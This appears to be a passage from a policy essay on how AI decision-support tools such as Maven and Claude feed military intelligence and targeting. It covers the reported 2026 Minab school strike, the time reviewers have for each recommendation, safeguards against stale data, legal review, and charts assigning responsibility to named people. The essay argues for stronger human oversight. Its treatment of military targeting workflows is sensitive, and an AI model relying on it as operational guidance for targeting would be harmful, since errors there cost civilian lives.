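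Software that decides what analysts read should be treated as important until someone has sampled what it rejected. Suppose it discards 10,000 messages, and a linguist reads a random 200 of them and finds two that matter. The best estimate is that it discarded about 100 relevant messages, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from a dozen to about 350. The minister should be told that the analysis may be missing that many. If the linguist had found nothing in a much larger sample, a line in the office's own copy would be enough.

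Analysts should not apply the test to their own papers alone. The officials in the CETaS exercise treated AI-derived findings with extra suspicion, which gives analysts a reason to play down their use of AI. Even a candid analyst can find that use hard to describe. Malphurs ends his article with a short notice stating that the argument, the selection of evidence and the final text are his own. In a longer note he explains that his first exchange with the model produced the core insights, and that he worked with it on structure and evidence. The two accounts are compatible, since he chose what to keep, but someone who read only the short notice would think the model had played a smaller role. A colleague with access to the logs can check whether the notice gives a fair impression.

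The sensible arrangement is to record every use of AI automatically and tell the minister about those that could change the judgment. Readers who want the full list can ask for it.

### The briefing

A briefing on one page can hold everything the minister needs. This example reports the fuel alert from the calculation above.

| Part | Example | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | The army will probably not attack this week, but the risk has risen sharply | The paper answers an easier question, such as whether the army could attack |
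| Probability | Highly unlikely (10–20%), up from a remote chance last week | The minister hears "highly unlikely" as "no" |
| Confidence | Low: there is one indicator, and the situation is changing daily | The minister takes low confidence to mean low probability |
| Provenance and age | One satellite image, 32 hours old; two other reports in the folder repeat it | The date of the report replaces the date of the image |
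| What AI did | Software found the lorries and an analyst confirmed them; nobody has checked the areas it did not flag | The same stock sentence appears on every paper |
| Strongest alternative | An exercise; last year's also moved fuel forward | The author picks a weak alternative that is easy to dismiss |
| Dissent | Logistics analysts put the chance at 25–35%, because there is more fuel than last year | An average hides the disagreement |
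| What would change the view | Up: field hospitals open or leave is cancelled. Down: the lorries go home | The list names signs that nobody is looking for |

The line giving the probability of war should also give last week's figure. A 15 per cent chance is more than one in seven, and a minister who reads only "highly unlikely" could decide to do nothing about a risk that has grown fifteenfold. If the minister has already decided to put troops on short notice at 10 per cent, the paper should point out that the estimate has passed that threshold.

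Technical detail goes in an annex. Before a decision that depends heavily on AI, CETaS recommends a short, optional session with an expert. This should take place before the meeting, so that ministers who know little about AI can ask basic questions without an audience. Afterwards, an official can ask the minister to say in their own words how likely an attack is and what the estimate is based on. This is an easy way to check whether the minister received the message the analyst meant to send, which the American standards treat as part of accuracy.

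The CETaS study did not cover targeting decisions, in which a commander may have only seconds to read. The same information then has to fit in one or two lines: "Probable missile launcher. Low confidence: one image, 40 minutes old. Found by software, confirmed by an analyst. Could be a fuel lorry." If the report must be even shorter, the age of the image and the alternative explanation should be cut last, because the vehicle may have moved and a fuel lorry may belong to civilians.

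Many commanders will see a finding as a symbol on a screen instead of a sentence. The Cipher Brief warns that high-quality visuals can suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports, and recommends overlays and pop-ups that show the uncertainty. A symbol could fade as the image behind it ages, and have a broken outline until an analyst has confirmed it. Commanders should be able to see that a detection is unconfirmed without clicking, because they won't click when they are in a hurry.

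Another article in The Cipher Brief proposes models that update their forecasts continuously. A minister's display of such forecasts should also show why they changed. If the chance of attack rises from 15 to 30 per cent overnight, the display should show whether a new report arrived, an analyst changed an assumption or the supplier updated the model, because only a new report would provide new information about the army.

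## Giving reviewers the time and information to refuse

A clear report helps a commander only if the commander can act on it. Approving a strike counts as a judgment if the person approving it could realistically have refused. To refuse, that person needs what meaningful human control requires, which is the evidence behind the recommendation, enough time to examine it and the authority to stop the process. They also need to be confident that stopping it will not damage their career. Officers need time and evidence together, because a full day studying a target reveals little if the screen shows only a label, and an officer who has every image but only 20 seconds to look will probably rely on the label anyway.

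### The school in Minab

US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during lessons on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran.

Counts of the dead differ. Iranian authorities first reported at least 175, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran*, and Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's final count as 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. The conflict monitoring group Airwars reports in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* that it identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Its count is the easiest to check because it publishes the names and ages.

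Most of the public information about the cause comes from anonymous officials who spoke to a few American newsrooms, mainly Bloomberg and CNN. Many other articles repeat those accounts without adding independent evidence.

The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, reports that between 2013 and 2016 the building was fenced off from the base, watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the Pentagon's target data, still listed the building as part of the base. The New York Times (2026), reporting on the preliminary investigation, said officers at US Central Command used this outdated data to create the target coordinates.

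One analyst noticed the change and in 2019 recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main target database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that staff then reviewed the building several times without updating the database. Senator Kaine (2026) complained to the defence secretary that the Pentagon had kept revalidating the school as a target despite the analyst's concerns. Reviewers who started from the same record and never saw the analyst's note could repeat the check for years and get the same wrong answer.

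There were also general warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them, Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first. That order makes sense for catching launchers that have moved, but it can miss buildings whose use has changed.

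The White House wanted an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to settle the target list, the officials told the Los Angeles Times. Preparing such lists used to take staff hours, but Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. Central Command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were never required, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised questions. It is also unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

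On this account, reviewers had little time and did not see evidence that already existed. Commanders had the authority to stop the strike but chose to go ahead. It is not publicly known whether anyone below them tried to stop it, but staff had a recent example of what could happen after unwelcome analysis. Cohen reports that the head of the DIA, General Jeffrey Kruse, lost his post after the agency's assessment of earlier strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted the president. There is no evidence that this kept anyone quiet about Minab.

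A UN fact-finding mission gives a partly different account. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had failed to verify it. The mission called the strike a war crime and the failure to verify the intelligence reckless. Both accounts could be true, since a false report about a commander would seem more plausible at a site labelled as military.

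The Pentagon's findings could settle much of this. The investigating officer submitted a report to Central Command in April, and a US official told CNN that the delay since then was due to a need for further examination. In October, officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. O'Connor (2026) notes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the report was still unpublished on 26 November, while members of Congress were trying to force its release.

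### What Maven and Claude did

People involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that staff entered the school into Maven with its wrong label, along with other possible targets, and that it came out as a recommended target for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained where that expectation came from.

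This is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that warnings existed and commanders bypassed them. The warnings may never have reached the screens of the people relying on Maven. Accounts differ on where the warnings were. Cohen refers to warnings in critical databases, while Aydogan, summarising an earlier CNN report, also describes alerts in the platform staff use to develop targets. If the warnings stayed in the databases, an analyst using Maven could have taken the lack of an alert to mean the data was sound.

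Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function has already caught some anomalies. Palantir added it quickly, which suggests that it could have built a similar check before the war if the Pentagon had ordered one. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

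Less is known about Claude's role. *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*, by Manson and Chang, reports that Central Command uses Maven with Claude and other AI tools to help generate "points of interest". The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither article establishes that Claude proposed, ranked or described the school. The public record also doesn't show how long anyone spent on the file or whether they opened a recent image.

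Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company did not know exactly how the armed forces had used its models. He called the strike "a really terrible thing" but said it had not broken the company's policies, because "a human makes the final decision" and he thought that principle had been obeyed. If Anthropic does not know how its models were used, it cannot know much about what the human did. Someone may well have approved the target by hand, but that person could have seen only the old label.

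There is a strong case that data and procedure are more to blame than AI. The label was wrong long before Maven existed, the analyst's note went astray in 2019, and commanders reportedly chose to bypass warnings. In March, a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) already described the probable cause as an intelligence error on the target list. Similar mistakes have happened without AI. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because of an outdated map.

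That argument explains where the error came from better than it explains why nobody caught it. Just Security suggests that software may have made an old mistake look like sound analysis. Maven also let staff produce targets much faster than before, while fewer people were left who might have questioned them. With slower tools, Central Command might still have struck the school, since Revolutionary Guard naval sites were high on its list. But it would have had to choose fewer targets, and somebody might have looked at each one for longer.

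### Twenty seconds or fourteen minutes

Nobody has published review times for the Iran campaign. The best-known figure is for Lavender, the Israeli system for identifying suspected members of Hamas. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that staff often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said the army knew from a sample that about one name in ten was wrong.

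The Israeli army disputed this account, saying that its systems only helped analysts cross-reference intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law. It did not say in its statement how long such an examination takes. The army may be describing a procedure as the rules define it, while the other account describes how tired officers carried out the same procedure. The two accounts may also refer to different steps, because a quick check of a name could come before or after checks of the location and the people nearby. Time-stamped records would show which explanation is right, but the army has not released any.

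If the officers' account is accurate, the check could catch very few errors. Confirming that someone is a man does not distinguish a fighter from a policeman or from a civilian with the same name.

A force can work out in advance how much time its reviewers will have. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours and ten reviewers are always on duty, which takes about 42 people working 40-hour weeks. Together the ten have 14,400 minutes, or 14.4 minutes for each recommendation. If two people must check every recommendation, each person has 7.2 minutes per recommendation.

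Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If careful review catches 80 per cent of them, 4 get through, and if hurried review catches 30 per cent, 14 get through. These rates are illustrative, and a force would have to measure its own.

| Review | Errors caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 80% | 4 |
| One hurried reviewer | 30% | 14 |
| Two hurried reviewers who miss different things | 51% | About 10 |
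| Two hurried reviewers who miss the same things | 30% | 14 |

Requiring a second person to sign off may therefore help less than giving one person more time to review. Two reviewers with half the time each would catch as many errors as the careful reviewer only if each caught about 55 per cent of them and they tended to miss different ones. At Minab, a second reviewer who used the same database would have seen the same label.

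The average of 14.4 minutes also overstates the time reviewers have at busy periods, because recommendations arrive in bunches. If 200 come in the first hour, ten reviewers have three minutes for each. A planned first strike is different because staff can prepare the list for weeks. The thousand targets of 28 February came largely from lists drawn up before the war, so the pace of the bombing did not by itself determine how long anyone could spend on a fixed building like the school.

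### Rules that make refusal possible

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay for the US National Defense University, argues that delays used to make people pause and reflect, and that AI removes many of these delays. It proposes compulsory checkpoints and decision logs to restore some of them. The essay reports no test of this idea, but Minab and the capacity sum suggest what the checkpoints should contain.

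The number of recommendations sent for review should be capped at what reviewers can properly check. Otherwise, the more the software produces, the less time reviewers have for each check. Suppose a proper check takes two people 30 minutes, and reviewers spend two-thirds of their shift on checks and the rest on breaks, handovers and written reasons. Ten reviewers on duty at all times can then handle 160 recommendations a day. If the software produces 1,000, the other 840 wait in order of priority. The commander can bring in more reviewers or drop some targets, but shortening the check should require a signed order.

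The system should automatically block a target when the data on it is stale. Before the Iran war, commanders could reportedly bypass the warnings. A block would keep the target off the approval list until somebody supplies recent evidence or a named officer overrides it. Each override should cover only one target, because an officer who could override 300 blocks with one click could bypass them as easily as warnings. The officer should also have to explain why the attack can't wait, and the override should expire within a day.

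The age limit should run from the date of the underlying evidence, not the date of the last review. Staff had revalidated the school repeatedly, so a limit based only on the last review date might have allowed the record to pass. Limits also have to fit the target. An image of a mobile launcher may be useless after an hour, while a month-old image of a warehouse may be good enough if someone has also checked what the building is used for.

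With so much old data, a block like this might have stopped most of the first day's list, and the pressure to switch it off would have been enormous. Reviewing old records therefore has to start in peacetime, with a monthly count of out-of-date records for the commander. If a first look at a fixed site takes 15 minutes, 1,000 sites take 250 hours, about one working day for 31 analysts. Difficult sites would take longer, and some would need new images. But at Minab even a quick look might have been enough, because commercial images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

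The Decoder reports that targeting experts suggested software could compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. This is sensible, but the comparison needs testing too. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked this same school as a target in 69 per cent of trials when shown satellite images from 2024 and 2025 in a company's simulation. That result is not evidence about the real strike.

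Any analyst who doubts a record should be able to place a hold on it from whatever tool they are using. The hold should follow the target into every system that displays it, and lift only when somebody has examined the doubt and written an answer. Under this rule, the 2019 note would have stopped the target or forced someone to explain why the note was wrong. Analysts may place too many holds, so the force needs enough people to answer them quickly and should not make holds harder to place.

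Reviewers also need protection when they refuse. A reviewer who refuses a target that turns out to be a real launcher may take the blame for any later attack from it, while one who approves a bad target shares the blame with everyone else who signed. Managers can reduce that imbalance by leaving approval counts out of performance appraisals and judging each refusal on the evidence available at the time. If time runs out before the reviewer decides on a fixed target, the target should count as refused. A commander can still overrule the refusal, but has to sign the decision by name and attach the reviewer's reasons.

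Random deep checks test whether the ordinary checks work. Each day a separate team picks 50 approved targets at random and spends a couple of hours on each. The team decides what the building is from a recent unlabelled image, then reads the file. In the example, about 1.4 per cent of approved targets are wrong after hurried review and about 0.4 per cent after careful review. A day's sample would contain at least one wrong target about half the time after hurried review and about a fifth of the time after careful review, so a day without errors is weak evidence that review is careful. A week's samples would contain on average about five wrong targets after hurried review and one or two after careful review. Where possible, the team should check targets before the strike so that it can stop strikes on the wrong ones.

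It should also study some strikes afterwards. Lewis told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, and that this matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. By early July, the American armed forces had not done their usual detailed intelligence review after the Minab strike. A US official said a separate investigation had replaced it, but other sources told CNN that both could have gone ahead at the same time. Those sources also said that Central Command had restricted access to interviews with the people involved, which could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets.

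### Signs of routine approval

A refusal rate is hard to interpret until deep checks give an estimate of how many recommendations are wrong, because a low rate is reasonable if an earlier stage has already removed nearly all the errors. Supervisors should look at several signs together and check whether each has an innocent explanation.

| Sign in the records | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
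|---|---|---|
| Most approvals take under a minute | The cases are simple | Give the same cases a deep check |
| Reviewers almost never refuse | An earlier stage removed the errors | Look at what that stage removed |
| The refusal rate falls on busy days | The intelligence was better on those days | Recheck a sample from the busiest hours |
| The same written reason appears in file after file | The targets are alike | Ask a reviewer to explain one from the evidence |
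| One officer signs overrides in batches | That officer was on duty | See whether the officer opened each file |

None of these should become a target. If supervisors demand at least five minutes for each file, reviewers will leave files open while they do something else.

### The cost of delay

Slower review can get people killed, because a launcher that isn't destroyed in the morning may be fired that afternoon. Central Command's planners hoped to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a slower campaign gives the other side time to move and shoot back. More time for human review also doesn't guarantee a good decision, and Amodei has a point when he says that military decision-makers make terrible mistakes even at the best of times.

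In the example, careful review prevents ten more wrong strikes per 1,000 recommendations than hurried review. If each wrong strike kills 20 people, that saves 200 lives, or one for every five recommendations. Careful review is worth the delay if the delay causes fewer deaths than that. This rough calculation counts every life equally, which some governments at war would not accept. Whoever sets the figures is therefore deciding how much risk is acceptable, and that person should be named.

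The harm from delaying a strike varies greatly between targets. If a launcher is preparing to fire at a city, a delay of minutes could lead to dozens of deaths, and commanders can agree beforehand on conditions for fast approval. A strike on a fixed building can usually wait. At Minab, Just Security considered the base next to the school a lawful target, and Central Command could have struck it on the first morning while leaving the school off the target list.

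The law already allows for urgency. It requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and what is feasible depends on the time and resources available. Just Security doubts that data years out of date could meet this standard for a fixed site whose change of use was visible in public images.

The Iran campaign so far offers little support for the larger claim that speed wins wars. By July Central Command's chief had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. A slower campaign might have done no better, but the result gives no reason to assume that careful review would have lost the war. Jack Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, worries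 that commanders will use the time AI saves to make more decisions instead of better ones.

Careful review would use only part of the labour that the software saves. A force would need about 63 reviewers on duty around the clock, or about 265 people working 40-hour weeks, to give each of 1,000 daily recommendations two 30-minute checks. Adding the 20 people who ran the US Army's targeting exercise with Maven brings the total to about 285, roughly a seventh of the 2,000 or more who staffed the targeting cell in Iraq in 2003.

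## Assigning responsibility to named people and keeping records

A colonel orders a strike on a grain warehouse that software had marked as an arms depot. An investigator questions everyone involved, and their accounts may all be true. The officer who keeps the target database says the building was a depot when it was added. The engineer who set up the display says nobody asked for it to show the age of the image. The analyst says he had four minutes and saw no warning. The lawyer says she read the analyst's summary, and the colonel says he relied on all of them. The supplier says its software only ranks the data the armed forces put into it.

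Philosophers have argued for twenty years about who is responsible in cases like this, mostly with autonomous weapons in mind. Some of their arguments are weaker when the software only gives advice.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article on machines that learn. We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If a machine keeps changing its behaviour as it learns, its maker and operator may be unable to do either. Matthias concluded that blaming them would then be unfair, and that society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

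Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He found nobody who could be when a robot chooses its own targets. The programmer cannot foresee the robot's choices, the officer who sent it did not make those choices, and punishing a machine is meaningless because it cannot suffer.

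Sparrow's argument about the officer does not apply to the warehouse case, because the colonel chose the target and the software could not attack. Matthias's point about knowledge still applies, since the colonel could not see what the software had left out. But ignorance excuses people only if they could not reasonably have avoided it. If the colonel never asked how old the image was, the colonel is to blame for not asking. If the colonel asked and a well-tested system displayed the wrong date, most of the blame belongs to whoever was responsible for that date.

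Dividing the blame in this way can also leave nobody whose fault is as large as the harm, for example if six people each made a small and excusable mistake. The SIPRI report *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes the "many hands" that shape a system's behaviour between its design and its use. Decision support enters the targeting cycle earlier than a weapon does and at more points, so it can be harder to trace why a force attacked.

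### The moral crumple zone

Institutions that need someone to blame for an accident often choose the person closest to it. In a 2019 article, Madeleine Clare Elish called this person's position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who built it. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but the control room light showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve was shut, and they took much of the blame.

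A target file marked "validated" can mislead an analyst, because the word may mean only that somebody reviewed the record, not that anybody looked at the building. The analyst's name is on the approval, but the person who decided what "validated" means may have left years ago.

The Pentagon's public position, as a Defense Department official puts it in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, is that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". This is legally sound, but in practice an investigation may stop at the operator, who usually has the least power to change the system. Elish's argument does not excuse an operator who could have checked and did not. An investigator should ask whether the operator had the evidence, time and authority to refuse, and if not, who withheld them.

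### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) tried to define the kind of human control that would make it fair to hold people responsible, and set two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge and to the relevant facts around it. The second, "tracing", requires that an outcome can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

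Testers can check tracking directly by taking 20 files on military buildings and adding to ten of them a credible report that families are sheltering inside. Those ten should drop in the ranking or carry a warning. If nothing changes, the system is not responding to a fact that could make the attack unlawful. If RUSI is right about how foot soldiers came to dominate the Lavender lists, those lists would also fail the tracking condition.

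Tracing is more difficult, because the tester understands the model but has never heard of the warehouse, and the colonel knows about the warehouse but doesn't understand the model. A ministry could also easily meet the condition formally by naming an engineer who understands the system perfectly but has no say over strikes. A stricter version would require everyone to understand the part they control, and one person with authority over the whole decision to answer for it.

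### What the law already provides

Many lawyers reply that the law leaves no gap in responsibility. Blanchard and Bruun report that states widely share the ICRC's view that a machine cannot be responsible. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States signed but never ratified, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation, even if no individual has been found guilty. Commanders answer for their own orders. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, they also answer for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

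This reply is mostly right, but criminal law leaves some cases uncovered. Attacking a civilian building is a war crime under the court's statute only if the attacker did it intentionally. A colonel who honestly believed that the warehouse held rockets has probably not committed one, even if the colonel was careless. Command responsibility doesn't apply because it depends on a subordinate's crime, and software cannot commit a crime. Military discipline covers some of these cases. American military law, for example, punishes negligent dereliction of duty whether or not anyone committed a war crime.

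A prosecutor using that law has to show what the duty was, who had it and what that person knew at the time. The remaining gap is therefore largely in proof and organisation. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) supports this view indirectly by listing what stops people from understanding an AI output. The model's workings may be unreadable, or the fault may lie in how sensors, software and displays interact. Users may also lack information about the data, run into official or commercial secrecy, or have no documents, training or time. Only the first two obstacles are technical, and an institution can do something about the rest.

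### What the law requires of the person who decides

Besides verifying the target and judging proportionality, people who plan an attack or decide on it must take constant care to spare civilians and choose weapons and methods that limit harm to them. If it becomes clear that the target is not military, they must call off the attack. Under the protocol, they must also presume that a building such as a house or a school is not being used for military action if there is doubt. Commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so the colonel could be wrong about the warehouse without breaking the law, but only if the colonel had checked it first.

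Human Rights Watch infers that the person deciding must have the training, information, time and procedures to make a real judgment. It also argues that armed forces that choose a fast, AI-driven method of attack cannot use the resulting time pressure as an excuse for skipping checks. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions, and states have not endorsed its argument in those terms. But the argument seems hard to rebut for a planned campaign against fixed buildings.

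According to Blanchard and Bruun, it is broadly accepted that commanders may rely on automated tools to inform these judgments, but only up to a limit. Nobody has settled where that limit lies. A cautious commander might rely on software for a fact, such as the number of lorries outside a building, if testers have measured its error rate on that kind of fact, but proportionality remains a reserved decision.

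### Legal review of the software

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Autonomous weapons clearly need such a review. Blanchard and Bruun find it much less clear whether decision-support software does, and states have not addressed the question systematically. The ICRC argues that software built into a weapon platform is a means of warfare, that software which influences how forces use weapons is a method, and that both need review. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on the Pentagon's rules, also want these reviews to be compulsory.

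The main objection to legal review is that almost any software can influence how forces use weapons, even weather forecasting software, and lawyers who had to review all of it would do the work badly. Another is that models change far more often than missiles do. A ministry can meet both objections by reviewing each use instead of each product, and only where software nominates, ranks or describes targets or estimates civilian harm. The lawyers would ask which legal judgment the output informs, how often the tool mistakes civilian things for military ones, whether the user can see the evidence, and what changes would require a new review. This is worth doing even if the treaty does not require it, because a state will struggle to show that it took every feasible precaution if no lawyer had examined the tool.

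In the United States there is pressure for faster and lighter legal review. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones. Lawyers should finish reviewing these weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, while equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, is exempt from extensive review. That exemption is reasonable for a microphone that detects drones, but if the Pentagon applied the same distinction to targeting software, a program that recommends thousands of targets might get less legal review than a bomb used to strike one of them.

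### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy in this area is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define what is appropriate. Most weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves need approval from three senior officials before development and again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, do not need this approval, but they still need testing, a legal review, trained operators and controls that the operators can understand.

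The directive excludes cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines and, most importantly for decision support, any system that is not a weapon system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. This seems right for separate software such as a map or a chatbot, but it is too broad, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that identify potential targets, point them out to operators or prioritise selected targets. The directive therefore applies to a detector built into an air-defence battery, but probably not to the same detector in a separate program that sends coordinates to the battery's crew, even though the crew would see much the same recommendation.

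The official who spoke to NOTUS also said the directive keeps a human operator in the loop. The directive does not require one, and much of it explains how to approve weapons that attack without further human intervention.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, and as of early December the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable", but the obligations in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, and it does not establish who is responsible for a mistaken strike.

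Proposals for the update differ widely. A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced people's ability to exercise judgment. Just Security argued for tighter definitions without a complete overhaul. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the Pentagon treat the software that runs the whole process, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would close the gap most fully, but it would also bring a lot of ordinary software under weapons rules.

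Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act that would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also create a repository for failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The definitions in the final text will determine whether the record-keeping rule covers software that only advises. The Pentagon's operational test office would do the checking, but the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that other parts of the act were still in dispute in early December.

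America's allies use different wording, according to a comparison on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education. Britain's rule calls for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while 42 states asked in September 2025 for "meaningful human control". A staff officer can't tell from any of these phrases who has to sign what.

### A responsibility chart

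Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend naming one person in the chain of command who answers for each engagement in which AI generated or recommended the target. This stops everyone from blaming someone else. But if the named person cannot see the data or delay the strike, this measure alone could make them officially take the blame for something they could not control. The chart below keeps one person responsible for the decision and gives everybody else a narrower duty. A ministry can enforce these duties even when a breach causes no harm.

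| Role | Duty | What they sign | What they must know | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Keep the record current and answer doubts about it | The date of the newest evidence they examined | How anyone established the building's use | Removal from the post; discipline for a false date |
| System owner | Keep the system to its approved uses | The approved tasks, users, thresholds and end date | Test results and actual use | Loss of authority to run systems |
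| Tester | Look for failures and report them | Error rates for each task, with sample sizes | How and where the system fails | Loss of accreditation; discipline for hiding a result |
| Integrator | Get dates, doubts and warnings onto the user's screen | A list of what the display shows, merges and hides | The model's limits and the staff's routines | Retraining; discipline or loss of contract for concealing a fault |
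| Analyst | Check the evidence and record doubts | What they examined and what they concluded | The target and the system's usual errors | Retraining for mistakes; discipline for claiming a check they did not make |
| Legal adviser | Apply the law to the evidence | The advice and the facts it assumes | The law, and where the harm estimate came from | Professional discipline |
| Commander or minister | Decide or refuse | The decision and the reasons for it | The main evidence, its age and the strongest doubt | Loss of command or office; trial where the law allows |
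| Supplier | Disclose changes and known faults, and repair them | The model version and its known limits | How it built and altered the model | Repair at its own cost, damages or loss of contract |

People should sign only for facts they are in a position to know. The data owner signs "the newest image I examined is dated 3 May", because nobody can honestly sign "this data is correct". In the warehouse case, the investigator can then use the chart to trace the error. If the data owner gave an honest date and the display hid it, the integrator and the system owner who accepted the display have to explain why. If the date was on the screen and the colonel approved the strike anyway, the colonel answers for that choice. The other signatures do not reduce the colonel's responsibility for the decision, but they affect how much of the error was the colonel's fault.

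Few organisation charts include the integrator, the person who fits an AI system into the staff's existing work. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) study this role in decisions on whether to use force. They observe that after a failure, people usually blame either the design or the user and overlook whoever connected the two. They give the example of Japan's naval codes in the Second World War. A mathematically strong code can still fail in use. Japanese staff repeatedly used the same codeword for a location, which helped American codebreakers work out that the target was Midway.

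Integrators need to understand both the developers and the officials, who may understand very little of each other's work. Many integrators are contractors whom a general or a minister can overrule or dismiss. Müller and colleagues warn that integrators may therefore keep quiet about problems, and recommend compulsory training for the role, regular discussions with senior users, minimum standards and clear rules on accountability. They argue from history and theory and do not measure whether these steps prevent errors. Requiring a signature from integrators would at least give them something they can refuse to provide, as long as their contracts protect them when they do.

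The supplier's duties should concern what only the supplier knows. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A company that cannot stop a use can hardly be held responsible for it, but it can be held responsible for concealing a fault. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* describes new Pentagon contract terms that show how a ministry could enforce such duties. Suppliers may have to hand over documentation on their language models, and must respond within 15 working days to a written complaint about an output. These terms cover factual accuracy and ideological neutrality. A clause on targeting errors would need a much shorter deadline, since a bombing campaign can hit thousands of targets in three weeks.

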